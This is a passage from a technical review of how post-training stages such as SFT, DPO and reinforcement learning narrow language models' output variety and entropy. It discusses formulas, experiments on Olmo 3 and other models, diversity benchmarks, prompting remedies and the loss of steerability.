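Under the idealised rule, the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers stays the same. Ordinary policy-gradient training, the family of methods behind most RLHF, doesn't preserve this ratio. The model samples likely answers more often, so the average change in an answer's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the logit of the first rises three times as fast, and the gap between them widens as long as some attempts still fail.

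An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues seems to show this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. According to their formula, the model should have kept the reference model's ratio between the two. Instead, across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain by the target distribution. Chance is a more likely reason. If a run happens to draw more correctly formatted 2s early on, 2 becomes more probable, so the model samples it more often and later updates reinforce it.

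Changing the target did help. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward of rarer good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. Many runs then gave 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, the same method produced more varied wording than two standard algorithms did, but no greater embedding distance.

### What determines the change in entropy at each step

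Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell steeply at the start of training. On average, 73% of the total fall took place in the first 200 of 2,400 steps, along with 76% of the gain in accuracy. They explain the fall with a formula for the next-token distribution, which *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives step by step. Raising the logit of a token by a small amount Δz changes the entropy H by about −p(log p + H)Δz. This is negative if the token's surprisal is below the average and positive if it is above. Adding up the effects for all tokens gives

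ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Since Δz depends on the advantage, entropy falls when the likely tokens are also the ones with high advantages.

In the earlier example, the tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the first leads to a correct answer, the average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and their covariance with log p is 0.17. An idealised step with η = 0.1 then lowers the entropy from 1.030 to 1.012 nats. If only the third token is correct, the advantages are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.8, and the covariance is −0.12. The same step then raises the entropy to 1.041 nats, because rewarding an unlikely token spreads probability more evenly at first.

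In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive, which fits with base models being right more often when they are confident. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that the better the starting model's probabilities already agree with the reward, the more entropy training will remove. They also point out that the simple formula treats every logit as separately adjustable, whereas in a real network an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others.

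Cui and colleagues used the formula to design Clip-Cov, which blocks updates for a small random share of the tokens with high covariance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared Clip-Cov with other changes to GRPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training. All runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had an entropy of about 0.37 nats per token and averaged 20.4% accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

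| Version of GRPO | Final entropy (nats) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default, probability ratio limited to 0.8–1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower limit reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| No limits | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% |
| Random blocking of positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% |

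Clip-Cov preserved far more entropy than the default, as the covariance formula predicts. But blocking positive-advantage tokens at random gave almost the same accuracy, so choosing tokens by covariance doesn't seem to matter much for performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

The table also casts doubt on Cui and colleagues' claim that models gain accuracy by losing entropy. They fitted accuracy as a constant minus a multiple of e^H, where H is entropy, which implies that accuracy peaks when entropy reaches zero. But in the table, final entropy varies by a factor of about 60 while accuracy varies by less than three points. In another run, Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy still rose to 45.4%.

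The limits in the table come from clipping, a safeguard that many of these algorithms use. They reuse each batch of samples for several updates, and stop pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to exceed 1 to reach the limit, so the limit never applies to it. Clipping at the upper limit therefore mostly blocks updates that would have raised entropy. Clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, as reported in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

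Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding errors from storing log-probabilities in a common 16-bit format make the computed ratio slightly too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, both of which reduce entropy.

Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because entropy also fell to 0.067 without it. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made only one update per batch, so no token could reach a clipping limit. Entropy still dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, most of it within 50 steps. They estimated how each token's update affected entropy and found that the updates that lowered it consistently outweighed those that raised it.

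### How much of this applies to preference tuning

Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar wording, is specific to preference tuning, since a program that checks a sum doesn't reward familiar wording. Graded rewards also have a larger effect in preference tuning. A reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so small differences in preference keep shifting probability toward the higher-scoring response. A checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so once all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, their advantages are zero and the reward for that prompt stops changing the model.

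The covariance formula also applies to RLHF, because RLHF uses policy-gradient algorithms, often with clipping. But the measurements above come from maths and coding runs, mostly without a KL penalty. A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference more strongly as it drifts, so entropy shouldn't fall as close to zero unless β is very small. None of these experiments shows how large the covariance is when the reward comes from raters' preferences.

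In its usual form, DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, without sampling from the model during training. It therefore has no clipping and no feedback loop in which likely answers are sampled, and so reinforced, more often. It does share RLHF's target distribution and any bias in the ratings. If DPO narrows a model's output as much as RLHF does, clipping and sampling feedback can't be the main causes of narrowing in preference tuning.

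## Which stage of post-training removes the variety?

Researchers first blamed RLHF for the loss of variety, partly because of a model that turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. Later measurements show that supervised fine-tuning can remove most of the variety before preference tuning begins. How much each stage removes seems to depend heavily on the data.

### How RLHF got the blame

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with the post-trained text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to the question, and it gave most of the tokens in that reply very high probabilities, often above 99%. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it favoured 97 by a wide margin, while davinci only slightly favoured 42. Even after the author changed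 some words partway through the reply about bugs, text-davinci-002 usually returned to the same closing sentence, that each individual must decide.

The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF". For months, the author discussed text-davinci-002's behaviour in those terms with dozens of people, and nobody objected. The author then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on the model, and published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* to correct the claim. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post, reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. In the follow-up's early experiments, text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than base models.

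Human preferences could still be a cause despite the correction, because raters had chosen the samples. Fine-tuning on the answers raters like best pushes a model in much the same direction as preference tuning, and the raters' preference for familiar text can enter through the data.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) made a controlled comparison of the stages on summarisation and instruction-following tasks. RLHF models handled unfamiliar kinds of input better than SFT models, but their answers were less varied, both for one prompt and across different prompts. The conference slides for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell) cite this finding for the claim that the loss "does not occur for SFT models". The finding does not establish this, because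 an SFT model can be more varied than its RLHF successor and still much less varied than its base model.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of whole outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently in that study, so the stage that looks responsible may depend on which one is measured.

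### Three routes through Olmo 3

The most detailed evidence comes from checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used about 500 prompts for most tasks.

The Think models learned from about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning that two other models had generated. The Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, drawn from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text before measuring, so the figures describe only the final answers. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's.

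| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 100 |
| After SFT | 38 | 62 |
| After DPO | 34 | 39 |
| After reinforcement learning | 38 | 34 |

SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think lineage and 38% in the Instruct lineage, while DPO removed 4% and 23%. The six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, kept 93% on average.

Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so this second round of SFT raised the variety from 38% to 62%. SFT therefore doesn't always narrow a model. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources probably explains the recovery.

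Much of the recovered variety was in poor answers, though. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, embedding distance rose from 0.09 to 0.28, but the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 96% to 52%. On another news dataset, CNN/DailyMail, that share fell from 97% to 20%. DPO brought both shares back to about 95% and removed most of the extra variety. The second round of SFT raised embedding distance in stories only from 0.24 to 0.28.

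The 23% that DPO removed from the Instruct lineage was also spread very unevenly across tasks. Six of the 15 tasks account for 83% of it: the two news datasets, two sets of maths problems, a test of common misconceptions and a test of predicting what a program returns. DPO removed 9% of the base model's variety for stories and 11% for contested questions. At least in these models, SFT had already caused most of the loss that people notice when they complain that chatbots all write the same story.

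Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little from the base model, so their 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. One RL-Zero model with longer training on code improved much more, passing 66% of attempts on HumanEval, a coding test, where the base model passed at most 18%. Its answers were about as far apart as the base model's, at 0.44 against 0.41, but its correct answers were closer together, at 0.07 compared with 0.12 for the base model and 0.09 for the final Instruct model. This is only one model on one test, but it is consistent with the experiments described earlier in which reinforcement learning drove token entropy close to zero.

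### More varied wording, less varied meaning

From the base model to the final Think model, embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks, while the corrected score for distinct n-grams rose on ten. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express the same content in varied words, like the four hiking suggestions in the earlier example.

Repetition within a single answer may also contribute. A base model that gets stuck and writes the same ten-word sentence 50 times adds 500 words to the total but at most ten different ones. Removing such loops raises the n-gram score even if the 16 answers become more alike. The score pools all the answers to a prompt, so it doesn't separate fewer loops from richer phrasing.

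### Switching off the reasoning

The Think models reason in writing before they answer. If this reasoning leads every sample to the same answer, skipping it should restore some variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answered directly.

On the 12 tasks other than summarisation, the final Think model's average embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model. Skipping the reasoning reduced accuracy from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval. Variety probably stayed low because SFT had trained the model on the final answers as well as the reasoning, so the learned answers remain when the reasoning is skipped.

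Karouzos and colleagues report that variety didn't recover on any task, but their figures for summaries contradict this. Embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and rose from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail. However, the share of summaries that the judge model preferred to the references fell from 38% to 13% for Reddit and from 98% to 50% for CNN/DailyMail, so some of the new variety may just reflect worse summaries. The models had also never trained on empty reasoning sections, which makes any result of this test harder to interpret.

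### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and the variety lost this way isn't worth recovering. Karouzos and colleagues' measurements of variety among correct answers, mentioned earlier, cover six tasks with checkable answers. The last column of the table shows the fall in variety among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MBPP is a second coding test.

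| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

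On every task except HumanEval, most of the fall remains when only correct answers count.

Karouzos and colleagues' own summary gives somewhat lower shares, such as the 83% for IFEval cited earlier. For MBPP it gives only 38%, which doesn't match their distances for either final model. A separate measure, the structural distance between correct programs, supports the higher figure. The researchers broke each program into a tree of nested operations and counted the shared parts. On MBPP, this distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it changed little, staying at 0.59 in Instruct and falling to 0.53 in Think.

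The split may understate the narrowing on hard tests. It includes a problem only if at least two of the 16 answers are correct, so for a weak base model it covers mainly easy problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions. A fairer comparison would use the same problems for every model.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, it can benefit less from majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. Voting works better when the samples don't all make the same mistake. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as far apart, and voting improved its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

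### What the Olmo comparison can't separate

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when and how sharply variety falls. This is plausible, but the Think and Instruct lineages differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. Their SFT data differ in source, format and subject, their DPO data also differ, and the Instruct lineage starts from a Think checkpoint. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the Instruct data would remove the difference in starting point.

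DPO also always comes after SFT. If either stage could remove the same variety alone, the loss would appear at whichever ran first. The two lineages end up at similar levels, 38% and 34%, as one would expect if the stages overlap in this way. Overlap doesn't explain everything, because DPO removed about 11% of the variety remaining in Think and 37% of that remaining in Instruct. Running DPO before SFT, or without it, would help show how far the stages overlap.

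The models that wrote the SFT examples had already been through post-training themselves. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, points out that models without RLHF can pick up ChatGPT's narrowness from training data that ChatGPT wrote. Some of the 62% loss in Think could therefore be an indirect effect of reinforcement learning or preference tuning in the two teacher models. Every checkpoint also comes from one family at one size, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

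### Why narrow data makes a narrow model

*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that once next-token training has converged, a model's average entropy on the training text equals its training loss. This gives a reason to expect SFT to copy the entropy of its data.

The proof asks what happens if every logit grows by the same small percentage. Write z for the logits, p for the distribution of the next token in the data and π for the model's distribution. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus log Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the loss at one position is

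loss = −Σ p log π = −Σ p z + log Z

Scaling up the logits changes the loss in proportion to Σ π z − Σ p z. At the end of training no small change can reduce the loss, so this difference must average to zero. The average logit is then the same whether the tokens come from the data or from the model, and replacing p with π in the loss gives −Σ π log π, the model's entropy. The loss also equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence of the data from the model, so on average

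entropy of model = entropy of data + KL(data‖model)

A converged SFT model is therefore at least as random as its data, on average. SFT makes the model less random than before if the fine-tuning text is predictable enough. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models and found that entropy closely matched the loss after both pretraining and SFT, and that SFT lowered entropy. The result covers token entropy on the training text, so it doesn't guarantee that a model's own stories will have as many plots as the stories it learned from.

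*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of data on content more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. A judge model then labelled the topics of the stories that the fine-tuned models wrote. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. This is the best causal evidence that SFT data matters, because the method, model and number of examples stayed the same. It doesn't show how much of the narrowing in commercial models comes from SFT data.

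They also found that the gap between base and post-trained models grows with size. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, larger base models wrote stories that varied more in features such as location, genre and characters, while larger post-trained models wrote stories that varied less. Larger models can fit the fine-tuning data more closely, which would lower their entropy if the data is narrow. But the public post-trained versions had also been through preference tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. In the three smaller models that Springer and colleagues trained with SFT alone, the gap was 1.38 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.83 at 1 billion and 1.68 at 2.5 billion, which is only weak support for steady growth.

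Their remedy is meant to keep the base model's range of subjects while changing how it responds. During pretraining, they insert short tags into the documents, such as a topic or a location. During SFT, each example response comes with tags, but the training loss excludes them, so the model doesn't learn to predict the narrower set of tags in the fine-tuning data. In use, the model first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the standard SFT model and its base model. Accuracy on school maths was about the same, at 36.4% against 35.4%. Since the remedy still includes SFT, fine-tuning on example responses evidently doesn't have to remove most of a model's variety.

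The training objective can affect variety as well as the data. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's full next-token probabilities, and developers can choose the direction of the KL divergence. When Zucchet and Linderman distilled post-trained Qwen3 models into a small base model, KL(teacher‖student) raised the student's entropy and KL(student‖teacher) lowered it. The direction affected entropy two to three times as much as whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text.

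### Does the narrowing start before post-training?

Some of the variety may be lost before post-training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared three open model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with their training data. For prefixes of three to five tokens, it compared the next two to four tokens in the corpus with the models' continuations. It measured variety as an effective number of distinguishable continuations, which treats similar ones as partly the same. With plain sampling, this number fell from 339 in the training data to 297 for OLMo, a drop of 12%, and by about 8% for the other two families. When the models always took the most likely token, the drop was 31% to 35%.

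Wu and Farnia's result can be true even though Zucchet and Linderman's equation implies that a converged base model is slightly more random than its data. The equation averages token entropy over whole training texts, while Wu and Farnia looked at very short continuations of very short prefixes. A base model could also raise its entropy by spreading probability over many unlikely tokens, yet still produce some common kinds of continuation too rarely. Because the measures differ, the 8% to 12% loss can't reliably be compared with the 62% that SFT removed from Olmo 3's Think lineage. Applying Wu and Farnia's measure to the checkpoints before and after SFT would show how the two losses compare.

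## Is the lost variety gone from the model or only hidden by its defaults?

Post-trained models can still produce much of the variety they don't show by default. Asking for several answers at once recovers a good deal of it, and rewording the prompt recovers some. Raising the temperature works less well. However, training that strongly favours one side of a question can leave a model unable to pick the other side when told to, although further training can restore this ability.

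### How narrow the answers are

Besides random number generation, West and Potts tested games in which predictable players lose. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 ten-round games against a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. The base version of Llama-3.1 70B won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. In a hide-and-seek game, a hider who chose at random would escape 86% of the time. The base model escaped 76% of the time, a version with only SFT 53%, and Meta's post-trained version 31%.

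They also ran four small poetry contests, each with five short poems from the base model and five from each of two post-trained models. In every contest, people found one of the base model's poems the most original.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of answers to more ordinary requests, such as "Tell me a riddle". It sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 post-trained models of 2024 and early 2025. Two answers counted as distinct if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A classifier judged this and agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 distinct answers out of ten and GPT-4o gave 2.9. The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and these were more varied than most models' answers. The study included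 no base models, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowness comes from post-training.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies also give similar answers. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from real users 50 times each. Within one model, the average embedding similarity between answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a set of phone cases. The paper does not establish whether the cause is shared pretraining data, similar post-training or training on text that other models wrote.

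These similarities are less striking than they look, because answers to the same prompt score high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured such pairs in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, for example one answer that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report that the share above 0.8 is two to three times as high among all same-prompt pairs, so part of the effect remains. The comparison is rough, because their figure seems to be based on averages per prompt instead of single pairs.

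Counting ideas gives clearer evidence of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers from the original study and in 81% of 750 answers from a different set of models. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same prompts, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

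### What other prompts bring back

Post-training could narrow a model's answers by changing what it says by default, while leaving the alternatives available to anyone who asks for them. Or it could damage the model's ability to produce those alternatives.

Yang and colleagues favour the view that post-training only changes the default. They suggest that base models already contain narrow, assistant-like paths, and that post-training steers the model onto them with stock openings such as "Sure". To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, with a much smaller post-trained model supplying the next word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. The base model's branching factor fell, and most of the smaller model's words came near the start of the answer.

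This suggests that post-training doesn't have to build a narrow distribution from scratch. Part of the fall may be automatic, though, because the method replaces the base model's choices where that model is least certain. The experiment also only makes a base model narrower, so it doesn't show that a post-trained model can be made varied again.

Cases where post-trained models give more than one answer provide a more direct test. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 time metaphors, 132 responses listed several metaphors, although the prompt asked for one. Of the 37 different comparisons in the whole sample, 26 appeared only in these lists. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 in the whole sample but 1.9 among the responses that gave a single metaphor. Some models can evidently produce the rarer comparisons but almost never choose one as their only answer. Five of the 15 models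 wrote most of the lists, so this may not be true of the others.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the loss of variety to raters' preference for familiar text, and they proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Software can then draw one joke according to the stated probabilities, so the model only has to describe a distribution, not sample from it.

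Asking for a list of answers seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. With the plain request, lists of up to 100 answers covered 92% of the possible answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93% for GPT-4o. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, coverage was 89% for the Llama model and 78% for GPT-4o. These questions test whether a model can recall alternatives, which is easier than inventing new plots or jokes.

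The items in a list also aren't independent draws. When West and Potts asked for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in one answer, the post-trained models used the numbers much more evenly than when they gave one number at a time. But their sequences most often contained no repeats, which would happen in only about one in 650 truly random sequences. Avoiding repeats is useful to someone who wants ten different jokes, but it is an error in a simulation that needs random draws.

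Rewording a request for a single answer has a weaker effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread from 13.8 to 44.8. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that a labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that couldn't be classified also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and some of those may be new ideas while others are just obscure. Rewording therefore reliably makes the most common idea less dominant, but it is unclear how many ideas it adds.

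### Why a higher temperature helps less

Raising the temperature increases the probability of unlikely tokens whether or not they make sense. Suppose a model asked to pick a number gives 7 a probability of 0.9, ten other numbers 0.009 each, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens one in a million each. At temperature 2, 84% of draws would be unsuitable tokens, and 7 would still be ten times as likely as any other number.

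In West and Potts's tests of 8-billion-parameter models, matching the base model's entropy didn't restore its variety. They raised the temperature of each post-trained model, up to 3, until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers it generated were still less evenly spread than the base model's, and much of the added entropy seemed to come from invalid outputs.

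Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable by discarding tokens that are far less likely than the top one. When Jiang and colleagues tried it at temperature 2, the share of cases with a similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%, a real but modest change. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is only weak evidence about other ways of restoring variety without retraining. An earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found that min-p produced no more diversity than ordinary sampling.

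### Can training remove the alternatives?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested directly whether training can damage a model's ability to take another view. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that represent opposite sides of a cultural value. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects different attitudes to uncertainty. There were six such values, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each side, for 12 runs per model. They then tested it on new questions in three ways:

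- Default: the model sees only the question, and the score is how often it picks the side it was trained toward.
- Steering: the prompt describes one side's principle and tells the model to answer accordingly. A question counts as a success only if the model follows the instruction for both sides.
- Recognition: the prompt describes one side and asks which answer expresses it. The model again has to be right for both sides.

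The researchers applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. The table gives the average SFT results for Llama-3.1. For the last column, they trained the one-sided SFT models further on recognition questions alone.

| | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
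| Follows steering to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues conclude that steering mostly fails because the model can't identify which answer matches the requested view, and only rarely because it refuses to give that answer. The scores don't quite establish this. Steering and recognition each require success for both sides, so a model that had learned to pick the trained side whatever the prompt would score zero on both, even if it understood the other view.

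Their free-text results suggest that much of that understanding survived. They asked the models to argue in their own words for the side opposed to their training, and a judge model rated how well the answers followed the instruction, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the answers still leaned toward the requested side. The rapid recovery after recognition training is further evidence of this, but the steering and recognition prompts are worded similarly, so practice on one may have carried over to the other.

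Recognition and steering can also change in opposite directions. In a second experiment with political survey questions, one-sided SFT reduced successful steering from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

A model can have a one-sided default and still be steerable. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, it picked the trained side by default almost every time, at every setting of β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Steering still worked on more than 80% of questions when the penalty was strong (a β of 2), but on less than 25% when it was weak (a β of 0.05). The model's default answers therefore didn't show how much steerability it had lost.

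Commercial models learn from many objectives at once, and the researchers didn't design these experiments to represent them. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished commercial model when they began, and it was highly steerable. But they also cite work by Sorensen and colleagues, who found released post-trained models less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks. Those tasks include imitating a person from a few example answers, which may be harder than following a plain description of a view. Ordinary post-training probably reduces steerability somewhat, but the near-total loss in the table looks like the result of unusually one-sided training.

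### Do users want more variety?

A common objection is that most people want one good answer, and someone who reads only one answer can't tell that the next hundred would be the same. The poetry contests of West and Potts give this some support. A base model's poem always won for originality, but people preferred a post-trained model's poem in three of the four contests. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

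*NoveltyBench* combines variety and quality in one score. Each answer that differs from all earlier ones earns its quality rating, from 1 to 10, and a repeat earns nothing. Later answers count for less, because the user may already have stopped asking. For ten answers and a "patience" of p, the chance that the user asks for another, the score is

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0)

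The researchers set p to 0.8. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The most varied model, Llama-3.2-1B, has low utility because many of its answers are poor. But the ranking depends heavily on patience. At a patience of 0.8, a model that repeats one perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, less than a model that gives ten different answers rated 3 each. At a patience of 0, only the first answer counts, and the larger models do better. The score is useful for brainstorming but poorly suited to choosing a model for looking up facts.

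Preference tuning also removes some variety that is worth keeping. In the programming tests by Shypula and colleagues, described earlier, preference-tuned models were more repetitive than models with only SFT, even among programs that worked.

Users also don't all want the same answer. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. A model that always gives the answer with the highest average rating will disappoint many users. They also found that reward models matched average human ratings less well among answers of similar quality. This is weak evidence of a flaw in reward models, because small differences in quality are harder for any scoring method to detect.

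### Arithmetic, fiction and contested opinions

For arithmetic, losing variety in the final answer is usually an improvement because only one answer is correct. But correct solutions can also become more alike, as they did in Olmo 3. This may considerably hurt a system that makes many attempts at a hard problem, though it hardly affects someone who asks for one solution.

Many different stories can be equally good, so fiction loses something when a model's stories are alike, even if each one is pleasant to read. Someone who reads one story may not notice, but a teacher who receives 30 similar stories from a class will. The evidence from lists and reworded prompts suggests that much of this variety is hidden rather than gone. Users have to know to ask for it, although a company could reword prompts automatically.

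More random answers would be a poor remedy for contested opinions, because a person who asks the same question twice shouldn't get opposite advice by chance. It matters more that the model presents the main views and can argue for a particular one on request, so a loss of steerability is more serious here than a narrow default.

The default still matters, because many users won't ask for another view. Dierking and colleagues simulated raters who favoured one side on 75% of questions and the other on 25%. After RLHF with a very weak KL penalty, the model picked the majority's side on 93% of new questions, about as often as when the raters had been unanimous. With a 55/45 split, it picked the majority's side on 70%.

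They propose letting developers choose how often each view should appear, and adding a penalty when the model departs from that target. In theory, the best policy gives each view a share proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If RLHF alone would produce a 95/5 split and the target is 50/50, an α of 0.5 gives about 81/19. The relative probabilities of different answers that express the same view stay as they were under RLHF.

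In two preliminary runs, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while raising the reward on another. Because this version measures the mix across all relevant questions together, a model could meet a 50/50 target by taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, and still give only one side to someone who asked a single question.

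## Does post-training make a model's confidence less accurate?

Post-training usually makes a model's confidence less accurate on factual questions. Post-trained models tend to be right more often than their base models, but their confidence rises by more than their accuracy. The size of the effect and the training stage that seems to cause it depend on which kind of confidence researchers measure.

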